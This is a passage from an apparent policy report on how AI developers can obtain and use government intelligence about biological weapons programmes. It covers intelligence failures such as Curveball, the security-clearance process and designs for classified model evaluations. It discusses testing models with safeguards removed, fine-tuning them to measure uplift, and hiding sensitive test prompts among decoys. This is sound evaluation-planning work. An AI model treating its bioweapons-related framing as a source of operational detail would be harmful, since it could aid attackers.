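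Early in 2000, American intelligence agencies began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service was questioning him and would not let the Americans do so. By September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service had passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable, which it considered the analysts' job.

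Official assessments became more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000, analysts wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2002, the agencies' joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The estimate cited multiple sources for the claim about mobile plants, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. The Defense Department had already issued a notice calling one of those three a fabricator, but had not withdrawn his report. Another recanted in 2003.

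US intelligence had plenty of warnings about Curveball. In April 2002 a second foreign service, although inclined to believe much of what he said, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators". Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. A CIA division chief who heard that Curveball might be inventing things did not at first think it mattered much, because he assumed there was other evidence. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had not heard these doubts when he presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003.

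CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. By then they had travel records showing that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a biological plant. The CIA withdrew his reports that May. The commission wrote that "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

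One reason a CIA memorandum gave for believing Curveball was that US contractors had replicated the design he described and that "it works". The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* relays Leitenberg's questions about what this replication involved. Whatever the contractors built, their success showed only that such a plant was feasible. Someone testing an AI model could make the same mistake by taking its success on a hard task as evidence that somebody is attempting that task.

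According to the Arms Control Association, the commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, and acknowledged that intelligence on other countries' programmes, such as North Korea's and Iran's, was not much better. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used those conclusions.

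The first Iraqi error helped cause the second. Analysts who had underestimated the programme in 1991 were determined not to do so again, and came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the programme was well hidden. An agency that has recently missed a threat may therefore overstate the next one it reports.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with thousands of members, began trying to make biological weapons in 1990. It released what it believed to be a toxin at several places around Tokyo that year, and in the summer of 1993 it sprayed bacteria from the roof of its building in the Kameido district. Nobody is known to have caught a disease from either attempt. Neighbours in Kameido complained about the smell, and local officials took a sample. When scientists tested the sample years later, they found a strain that posed little danger to people.

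The authorities understood none of this at the time. In June 1994 the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. They later found chemical traces near one of the sect's compounds and were preparing a raid when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing at least 13 people. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee investigated that autumn and found that American agencies had not regarded the group as a threat, although it had recruited and bought equipment abroad.

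An agency that counted serious biological attempts in 1994 would have missed the best-known terrorist programme of the decade, because the programme was failing and police have little reason to look for an attack that makes nobody ill. Secret counts of attempts are therefore likely to be too low as well, though perhaps by less than public ones.

Much of what is known about why Aum failed is public. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security, and attributed the failure partly to gaps in hands-on knowledge. Some earlier accounts had greatly exaggerated what the sect achieved, and Leitenberg showed in a 1999 article how such claims about its biological work had spread as writers repeated one another.

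### Why biological programmes are hard to observe

A nuclear weapons programme usually needs large plants and unusual materials, and instruments can detect a test explosion from thousands of miles away. A biological programme may fit into a few rooms and can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. A satellite photograph of the building does not show what the staff are growing. Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union, was enormous but looked like a pharmaceutical company.

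UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program partly because Iraq had imported far more of one laboratory supply than its small civilian industry could use. The same order might attract no attention in a country with a large biotechnology sector. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that after the inspectors left in 1998, US agencies had difficulty telling whether activity at known sites was related to weapons.

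Even physical access to suspect equipment may not settle what it was for. In 2003 coalition forces captured two trailers in Iraq, and the CIA judged them to be probable mobile biological plants. Investigators who examined them exhaustively concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Inspectors can also miss real weapons, and a biological programme would have less to hide than a chemical one. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, Syria's government announced in May 2026 that it had found chemical weapons, including more than 50 bombs, that the Assad regime had hidden from international inspectors.

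In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) acknowledges that technologies with both civilian and military uses make it harder to detect new weapons or track their development.

### What no company could have found

Developers still need government intelligence, because a defector like Pasechnik is unlikely to take his story to a software company. Britain could protect him, compare what he said with other intelligence and, together with the United States, press Moscow to open the sites. Iraq admitted its earlier programme because UN inspectors had legal powers to enter buildings and demand answers, and because an insider had fled. Insiders like Pasechnik and Kamil are also the most likely to know where the work got stuck, which photographs would not show.

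Curveball also looked like such an insider, and his reports were detailed and technically plausible. But British officers could question Pasechnik themselves, and a second defector and a series of inspections later confirmed his account. The Americans had no such access to Curveball, and most of the support for his story came from unreliable people.

Useful defectors are rare and may arrive long after the work began. An assessor should expect governments to know a lot about a few programmes, some of it years old, and very little about others. If an agency says it has seen no sign of a programme, the assessor needs to know whether the agency would have expected to see one if the programme existed.

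### What US agencies say in public now

The State Department's April 2025 report on compliance with arms-control treaties (State Department, 2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's judgement that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The department made the same kind of finding about Russia but was more guarded about China. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department described continuing Chinese military research on biology and toxins with potential weapons applications, and said China was using AI in the work.

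Eleven months later, the US Intelligence Community used more cautious wording, judging that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional biological agents. Under the agencies' own writing standards, "probably" means a likelihood of 55% to 80%. The assessment also says that Iran, before the US military operation against it in 2026, had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. It says most states with chemical or biological programmes developed the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings, though some have pursued large-scale battlefield capabilities. Its discussion of novel biological threats mentions synthetic biology and genome editing but not AI.

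These statements can both be true, because a country may have the capability without an active programme. Neither identifies the obstacles a programme still faces. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an earlier edition of the compliance report, which covers all kinds of weapons, offered little evidence for its accusations.

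A country's absence from such a report is weak evidence that it lacks biological weapons capabilities. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), the 2018 edition covered only Russia on biological weapons, and the 2019 edition added other countries. The State Department now says that North Korea, which the 2018 edition left out, has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

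Officials can also make claims that bypass the usual process. On June 12, 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, then led by Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it had evidence of a secret network of 120 US-funded laboratories abroad, 40 of them in Ukraine, doing research on dangerous pathogens. The Pandora Report, which is openly hostile to Gabbard, found that the declassified evidence amounted to four slides. None came from a finished intelligence assessment, and two came from a Russian disinformation briefing. Ukraine denied the allegations. Three months earlier the intelligence agencies had judged that adversaries probably keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because they believe the United States has them too. If so, the announcement may have strengthened one of their reasons for keeping them.

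### Biodefence capacity since 2025

The visible part of US biodefence shrank in 2025 and 2026. The Pandora Report says that Gabbard dismantled the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated intelligence work on biological threats. The Silberman-Robb Commission had recommended such a centre in 2005, after the intelligence failure over Iraq. Gabbard's office said in August 2025 that other parts of the organisation would take over the centre's core functions, so the analysts may still be at work.

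Other cuts affected research. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped experiments at its high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, which is separate from the Homeland Security laboratory there. That August the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million.

Governments have meanwhile put more effort into testing AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, a role in evaluating models for biological and other security risks. Britain has its new AI Biosecurity Lab. These bodies can find out what a model can do, but they do not recruit defectors or study foreign programmes, so they cannot replace the people who do.

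Nobody outside government can say whether secret intelligence work on biological weapons has shrunk too. The United States publishes its total intelligence spending but not how much goes to this work. A developer about to rely on an agency's judgement could reasonably ask how many people still work on the question and when they last reviewed it.

### Questions to put to an intelligence claim

An assessor will rarely see the raw reports behind a claim, but an agency can often describe its evidence without identifying anybody. The most valuable detail is the number of independent sources, which is found by counting the people who had their own access to the facts, not the documents.

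An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a group is seeking a weapon, and that a report saying so is three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to about 43%, and four independent reports raise it to about 95%. If all four came from the same person, the probability is still about 43%, or lower if that person had a reason to lie. The CIA later hypothesised that Curveball had lied because he wanted permanent asylum.

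Anyone judging the age of evidence should consider when the events happened as well as when they were reported. Curveball began talking in 2000 about events from as early as 1997, and the agencies relied on him in 2002. A delay that long may matter for assessing AI models even when the source is honest. If a defector left a programme five years ago because nobody could solve a technical problem, a current model may be able to help solve it. The old report can identify a task to test, but it can't show that the programme is still stuck.

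US agencies use "confidence" to describe the quality of their evidence and express likelihood separately. An analyst may think something is probable on weak evidence, so the assessor should ask for both judgements. Other ordinary words can also have special meanings. The commission found that when the 2002 estimate called Curveball "credible", the word apparently meant only that what he said was technically plausible. The assessor should also ask whether any agency disagreed, and whether the claim comes from a reviewed assessment or from something less formal, like Gabbard's slides.

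The agency should also be able to say what evidence would count against its claim and whether anyone has looked for it. In a memorandum on the mobile plants, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspection body, "indicate they are well hidden". A search doesn't test a claim if finding nothing is taken to support it as much as finding something would. Before accepting that a group lacks expertise rather than materials, a developer could ask the agency what it would expect to see if the group lacked materials instead. If the agency has no answer, the developer should treat the claim as one possible threat model and check whether its safeguards would still make sense under another.

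## Getting company staff and premises cleared

An agency that answers these questions properly will often have to reveal classified information, such as how many sources it has and how much it trusts them. The developer therefore needs someone with clearance to hear the answers. In the United States, a company and its employees can be cleared only if a government body first wants the company to do classified work, and several other approvals must follow.

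The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation (32 CFR Part 117), sets the rules for companies. It was designed for defence contractors, which need classified information to build something for the government. It is an awkward fit for an AI developer that wants advice on a product it sells to the public.

### Finding a sponsor

An agency that needs the company for classified work can sponsor it, as can a cleared contractor that wants to bring it into such work. The sponsor has to show that the work requires access to classified information, usually by pointing to a contract. A developer's wish to know more about its attackers is not enough unless an agency adopts it as its own need. An agency could do so by hiring the developer to help with a classified evaluation, a test of an AI model that uses classified questions, threat information, premises or scoring.

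The company continues to depend on its sponsor after that. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets most contractors, but it limited this work when federal funding lapsed in autumn 2025. DCSA's *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume* (2025) announced a restart on November 3 only for contractors supporting activities exempt from the shutdown. DCSA's *NISP Notification* (2025) required an agency official to confirm that each new clearance was necessary for such an activity and to list the people by name. A developer whose biosecurity briefings were a courtesy would presumably have had to wait.

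The regulation includes one programme that needs no procurement contract. Under section 117.22, the Department of Homeland Security can clear selected employees of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that it can share classified information about cyber threats with them. No equivalent programme exists for biological threats.

### Clearing the company

Once it has a sponsor, the company can seek a facility clearance, an official finding that it may receive, hold and work with classified information. It must be organised under US law and have a record of honest dealing. It must also name a senior manager, a facility security officer to run the security programme, and an official responsible for insider threats. All three must be US citizens with clearances at the same level as the company's. The board can formally exclude other directors and executives from classified information,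 and the company does not have to obtain a clearance for its head of safety.

DCSA then examines whether a foreign person or government could use shares, debts, board seats or contracts to influence the company in a way that exposes classified information. This matters for AI developers because they have raised money worldwide. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. A foreign minority stake doesn't rule out a clearance, but DCSA may require protective measures. For a small stake, a board resolution that denies the investor access to classified information may be enough. Foreign owners who control the company may have to transfer their voting rights to government-approved US citizens.

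The company describes its foreign ties on a standard form. At a March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that the form's question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals (minutes in Information Security Oversight Office, 2026). An AI developer with business customers in dozens of countries could have thousands of such deals.

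DCSA aims to vet companies and their foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It wants any protective measures in place within 45 days on average. These are targets for a modernisation programme, and they exclude the time companies spend preparing the paperwork.

### Investigating the people

Each employee who needs access fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Companies may request clearances only for staff whose work requires them, so a developer can't get its whole safety team cleared in case it needs more cleared staff later.

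DCSA presented its latest average times for contractors to an industry advisory committee in 2026, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported them:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

More than half of the wait at either level comes after the investigators have finished.

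The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives a more favorable figure. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts investigations for high-risk posts, including Top Secret ones, at 60 days, down from 157. That figure covers only the investigation stage and the fastest 90% of cases, and the council expects its reported times to lengthen when it starts counting every case. It also reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

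The averages may not be very accurate either. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "significant data reliability issues" in the government's clearance data. GAO has also found that the average time for new Top Secret clearances increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. A recruiter's blog post, *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, gives an official average of 205 days for high-risk vetting across government in early fiscal 2026, against a mandated target of 75. A developer would be sensible to plan for seven or eight months, though clearance may come sooner.

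Getting access to intelligence often takes longer than getting a clearance alone, because agencies keep much of it in compartments that require additional approval. The legal research institute LawAI estimates in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that a Top Secret clearance with access to these compartments takes at least six months and often a year or more. It adds that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage many people in Silicon Valley.

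The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start their jobs after a preliminary check, while the full investigation continues. For many jobs this is a reasonable risk, because new employees can do useful work before they see any classified information. But a biosecurity researcher who needs a clearance only to read intelligence gains little from starting early, unless the agency that owns the intelligence accepts the preliminary result.

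### Rooms, computers and need to know

A company can hold a facility clearance without storing classified material on its own premises. Its staff can read documents at an agency's building, which is the cheapest way to begin and may be enough for an occasional briefing. To keep documents on site, the company needs approved storage. For compartmented intelligence, it needs a specially built room. The government inspects this room and bans phones from it. Classified computers need their own authorisation and must stay off the company's ordinary network.

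Developers do nearly all their work on that ordinary network. An engineer might read in the secure room that a group had struggled with a certain kind of problem, and want to test the model on it at her desk. But she could not type the problem into her usual tools if its wording, or her reason for choosing it, would reveal what she had read.

Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared employee may see only the classified information her task requires. The agency that holds the information decides what she needs separately for each subject, so approval to read about one country's programme does not extend to another's.

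### Clearances that developers already hold

The US government does not publish a list of cleared companies, so outsiders have to use contracts and announcements to infer which developers have clearances. Microsoft and Amazon have run classified cloud services for years. Google's public-sector subsidiary sells an isolated version of Google's cloud for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks and said its own cleared personnel would be involved.

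A developer can also sell to the military even if few of its own staff have clearances. Anthropic's models reached classified networks in 2024 through Amazon and Palantir, a long-established defence contractor.

None of these contracts by itself gives the company access to intelligence on biological weapons. An engineer who keeps a chatbot running on a military network may hold a Top Secret clearance, but her task doesn't require her to know which groups want a pathogen. Her company would have to persuade the agency that holds that intelligence to share it, and that may not be the agency that signed the contract. The company's structure can also be an obstacle. If a subsidiary holds the clearance, the parent may have formally excluded itself from classified information, and the parent's executives usually decide whether to release a model.

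A contract can also end for reasons unrelated to biology. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A biosecurity team whose clearances depended on that contract could have lost access because of a dispute it had no part in.

### Why citizenship matters

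Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. Naturalised and dual citizens are eligible, although investigators will look closely at their foreign ties.

Part 117 has a narrow exception called a limited access authorization. A company can seek one for a non-citizen with a rare skill that is urgently needed for a particular contract, if no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, and it excludes intelligence information and anything the government would not release to the person's own country. Under the executive order on access to classified information, investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A French virologist might join a Secret contract to develop a detector, but she could not use the authorization to read an intelligence report on who is trying to make a weapon.

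LawAI notes that the citizenship rule excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in America. A developer can't easily solve this by hiring only citizens, because US law generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents or refugees for lacking citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Even if it could, the people who built a model understand it best, and some of them may not be citizens.

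In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman, the former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, accepts the restriction. She thinks spreading sensitive information widely through AI companies is neither realistic nor appropriate, especially where non-citizens are present, and she expects the cleared group to stay small. She is probably right about reports that could expose a source. Her position is less persuasive for a general conclusion about where attackers get stuck, which an agency could put below the tear line, the point in a classified report where text written for uncleared readers begins.

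In Britain, too, individuals need a sponsor, and a company needs its own clearance before it can keep material marked Secret on its premises. Britain is more flexible about nationality, but officials normally look for about five years' residence for Security Check, the level for regular access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to Top Secret. Some posts and documents are for British nationals only. A German researcher who has spent six years in London could therefore see some British secrets, but not intelligence that the United States had supplied on condition that only British and American nationals read it.

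### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, plugged into a USB port. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often covered confidential research and the company's dealings with the government. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said protecting such technology was one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities".

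The charge was still unproven in November, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that he was indicted for intercepting conversations, not for economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making recordings. His lawyer denied that he had any "special or covert ties" to that government.

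Prosecutors later conceded that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. They also said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

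Officials have nevertheless treated the case as a warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited it as evidence of "the lengths that people will go to" to overtake the United States, though Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. An agency deciding whether to brief a developer will ask who else might be listening, and this recorder was in a room where executives discussed government business.

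If the allegation is true, it supports using secure rooms more than it supports excluding foreigners. Guards at an approved room stop citizens and foreigners alike from carrying in electronics. Vetting is less dependable. Jack Teixeira, a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023 and is serving 15 years in prison for it.

Developers can also vet staff themselves, without waiting for a sponsor. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and elsewhere, whose priorities included personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. According to Hersman, the June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to partner with companies on matters including vetting. A company's own checks would not entitle anyone to see intelligence, but they might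 make an agency more willing to sponsor the company.

### A biosecurity team of ten

Suppose a developer has no facility clearance, and four of the ten people on its biosecurity team are not US citizens. An agency agrees to sponsor the company and wants the team to have Top Secret access. The six US citizens apply for clearances.

The company has already spent some months on its paperwork. If DCSA meets its targets, it takes 14 days to vet the company and 45 more to put protective measures in place. The six people then wait an average of 243 days for their clearances, for a total of 302 days. If the agency can process the people and the company at the same time, the total might be as low as 243 days.

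A fair guess at the time between model releases is 75 days, based on the gap between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. At that pace, a developer would release three models in 243 days and four in 302. It can't wait for a worrying test result before it starts getting staff and premises cleared, because outside testers such as SecureBio may deliver their findings only days before a release.

All six people on the team are unlikely to be cleared by the average clearance date. If each has an even chance of being cleared by then, and their cases are independent, the chance that all six are cleared is 1 in 64. Someone may also withdraw, or be denied clearance because of past drug use or a relative abroad.

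If all six citizens on a team of ten get clearances, only a third of the possible pairs of colleagues (15 of 45) can discuss classified information. If the agency decides that only two of the six need to know about a certain group, just one pair can discuss it. The person who trains the filters may be one of the four uncleared non-citizens, and the other six must remember at every meeting what they can't mention.

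The developer could move the four to other work, but it would then lose their expertise on the problem it wanted the intelligence for. A better plan is to decide which two or three people most need access and start their clearances well before a model is ready. A clearance is not tied to a model, so the delay does the most damage the first time.

### Faster arrangements and how they fail

A developer that can't wait has several other options. The times below come from LawAI, the Performance Accountability Council and DCSA's averages, except the estimate for read-ins, which assumes an agency is keen to share.

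| Arrangement | Speed | Depth of access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time read-in | Days or weeks | One briefing on one subject | No way to return to the evidence later |
| Secondment to an agency | Three to six months for hiring, and possibly longer for the clearance | Potentially deep | The employee cannot take the secrets back to the company |
| Special government employee | As for a secondment | Potentially deep, for up to 130 days a year | Conflicts of interest |
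| Hiring someone already cleared | About two days to transfer within the Defense Department, weeks or months between agencies | Whatever the new task requires | Few candidates know both biology and AI |
| Small cleared group | 197 to 243 days on average | Continuing, on approved subjects | Colleagues cannot hear the reasons for its advice |

A one-time read-in gives a person limited, temporary permission to see specific classified information. In February 2018, federal agencies used one-day read-ins to brief state election officials on threats to voting. An agency could use the same method to tell a developer's head of biosecurity that a certain danger was real. But she would have an hour, perhaps without notes, to find out how many independent sources the agency had and how old their information was. If the next model turned out to be good at something the briefers hadn't mentioned, she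 could not go back and search the intelligence for it.

Secondments to government let people work with the intelligence for months. The main US law for lending staff to federal agencies, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities and some non-profits but not for-profit companies, so employees of the largest developers have to join the government by another route. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to LawAI, and secondees who have never held a clearance still need one. They return to their companies with better judgement about the risks, but the law bars them from explaining the classified basis for it.

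A special government employee is a temporary official who can serve for up to 130 days in any 365 and, unlike most officials, may keep drawing a salary from an outside employer, such as an AI developer. But criminal law bars all federal employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their own financial interests or their outside employer's. An OpenAI engineer with shares in the company would be most useful on questions about OpenAI's models, but without a waiver she could not help an agency decide whether the next one is too dangerous to release. She might also be barred from working on a decision about Anthropic's models if it would predictably affect her shares.

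A company that hires a former intelligence analyst avoids most of the clearance investigation. It still needs a sponsor and a facility clearance, because an analyst who joins an uncleared company loses access to classified material. Any classified information she remembers from her old job stays classified. Unresolved security alerts can also delay a transfer, and industry representatives told DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for when alerts will be resolved. Even if the transfer goes quickly, an analyst who knows a lot about foreign laboratories may know very little about language models.

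Agencies can also send an official to work at a developer. Hersman, who wants a permanent government centre for sharing AI threat information, suggests liaison assignments and staff exchanges. A cleared official could watch the model being tested and notice when an answer touched on something secret. But the official would need the agency's approval before telling anyone why the answer mattered, and employees might be less candid with a government observer in the room.

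A small cleared team gives the developer the most lasting access, and Hersman thinks this is the realistic model, supplemented by read-ins. The team's members then have to advise colleagues who aren't cleared, which is difficult when they can't explain their reasons. Suppose a cleared adviser reads that a hostile group with trained staff keeps failing at one kind of laboratory problem. She tells the engineers to block troubleshooting questions about it. They ask whether they can exempt hospital laboratories, which send hundreds of these questions a week. The answer depends on whether the hostile group has people in hospitals, and she can't tell them that it does, or even that this is what matters.

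Engineers who follow a cleared colleague's rule without understanding it may block too much or leave an obvious gap. Or they may decide that an unexplained instruction isn't worth annoying hospitals for. They can't tell if she has misread the report, or if it rests on a single unreliable source. If she insists on refusing one particular hospital, they may guess the secret anyway. If she leaves a year later, nobody on the team will know why the filter exists or whether it is safe to remove.

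A second cleared person would help, since the two could check each other's interpretation and one would remain if the other left. Before the cleared employee goes to the secure room, the engineers can also write down several possible filters and how many legitimate users each would block. She can then pick one, and they will at least know its effect on legitimate users.

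## Testing a model with classified material

A cleared adviser who reads that a hostile group keeps failing at one kind of laboratory problem will want to know whether her company's model can solve it. Someone then has to test the model on that problem, or on one similar enough for the result to be informative. Developers usually run thousands of questions overnight on their own servers and discuss the results with anyone interested, but they can't run a classified evaluation that way.

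No government appears to have published a procedure for a classified biological test. The likely steps are fairly clear, though, because US officials planned much of the process for testing nuclear risk in 2024, and unclassified biological tests raise many of the same problems.

### Agreeing the question

Before testing begins, the developer and the agency should agree on which decision the result will inform and what score would change it. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, write that AI companies consistently tell them it would be useful for government to say which biological risks to test for. All three work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which in 2024 brought together specialists who identified seven model capabilities that could lead to the worst biological harms. The centre's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action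 Plan* recommends that CAISI start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities relevant to those outcomes, and only then write tests.

Working in that order stops testers from measuring whatever is easiest to measure. But anyone can rank outcomes by severity without classified intelligence, and a classified test is worth running only if its question depends on something secret. Testers can ask whether a model could help a trained team without revealing any secrets, and public tests already cover part of that question. It is more useful to ask whether the model could help with the step at which a particular programme failed, but everyone who hears that question learns that the agency knows about the programme.

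A classified test, like a biodefence experiment, may look like weapons research to other countries. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), Biden (2024) told officials planning classified biological tests to consider safeguards against this misunderstanding. At a minimum, the agency should write down the test's protective purpose and get legal review before it writes the questions.

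### Moving the model or moving the questions

The agency can ask the developer to copy the model onto a classified network, where cleared staff can enter classified material. This is technically feasible. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, supercomputers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories were the first to host leading AI models in classified settings. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security says that the Defense Department announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. But those agreements are for using models, and a developer may be less willing to provide an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

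The weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* calls unreleased weights high-value targets for foreign states that lack America's computing power. A copy on an isolated network is harder to steal over the internet, but the developer no longer decides who handles it. The developer could insist on a list of named users, a ban on further copies, and deletion when the test ends. In June 2026 President Trump accepted the principle of such conditions for cyber testing in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes government access to models subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements.

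The copy also goes out of date, because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. The agency may spend two weeks testing a version that is never released. The copy has no web search and perhaps none of the other tools that an attacker would have. The model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so it does not learn from the questions it is asked. But the record of the questions and answers is classified, so the engineers who could best explain a strange answer may not be allowed to read it.

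If cleared staff instead query the model on the developer's servers, they get the current version with all its tools. But the developer may log every prompt, and uncleared employees or an intruder may read them. The prompts can reveal a secret even when no single one contains it. For example, anyone who sees 40 questions about one laboratory step in the logs can infer that the step worries the agency. Testers can hide those 40 among several hundred decoys, but the decoys will stand out unless experts write them too and testers ask follow-up questions about them.

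A compromise is to ask unclassified questions on the developer's servers, move the answers onto the classified network, and score them there against secret information. Moving information onto a classified network is much easier than getting it off. Because so little of biology is classified, this approach is probably the sensible way to start. It doesn't work when the question itself would expose a source.

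| Arrangement | Questions the agency can ask | Version tested | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model copied to a classified network | Any the testers are cleared for | A frozen copy, often without its usual tools | Theft or misuse of the weights |
| Cleared staff query the developer's servers | Unclassified ones, perhaps with decoys | The current one | The pattern of prompts reveals what the agency knows |
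| Unclassified questions, classified scoring | Unclassified ones that still bear on the secret | The current one | The questions are too general to settle the point |

### Choosing which version to test

When a model refuses to answer, testers learn about its safeguards but not its capabilities. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have identical weights, but their scores differed by 15 points because one refused more often. The agency therefore needs to test a version with reduced safeguards to measure the model's capabilities, and the planned public version to measure what an ordinary user could obtain.

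Giving testers the version of the model without safeguards is the developer's largest concession. A thief would most want that version, so each extra person with access adds risk. But if the developer supplies only the public version, a low score may mean either that the model is harmless or only that its filters work, and someone may soon find a way around those filters.

Testers can go further and train the model on relevant material to see how much better it becomes. In the nuclear part of NSM-25, Biden told the Energy Department to test models both without significant modifications and, as appropriate, with changes that might improve their performance. Such training is the right way to learn what a state could do with a stolen copy. In biology, it would also create a more dangerous model than the developer built, and if the training material was secret, the new weights would have to stay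 on the classified network permanently. An agency should have a specific attacker in mind before it does this.

### Writing questions from threat information

Suppose an intelligence report describes a programme whose team could not get past a certain stage. The question writer has to turn that into a task that a model can attempt and an expert can mark, and decide how much of the original situation to keep. If the task keeps too little, it becomes an ordinary biology question, but if it keeps too much, everyone who works on the test learns about the programme, including people who need to know only whether the model can solve the task.

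Each question should have a note for cleared readers that gives the question's source and the source's date. If ten questions rely on the same defector, his mistakes could affect all ten.

Secrecy does help in one respect, since a model cannot have memorised unpublished questions. But a developer or contractor can keep questions private without classifying them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in autumn 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, scoring higher than their real ability warrants, and that Scale had withheld DualChem's data for that reason. Scale has tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. They typically got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

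If an agency only wants a test that models haven't seen, it can commission one like DualChem. Classifying the test is justified when the choice of questions depends on government intelligence.

### Finding a comparison group

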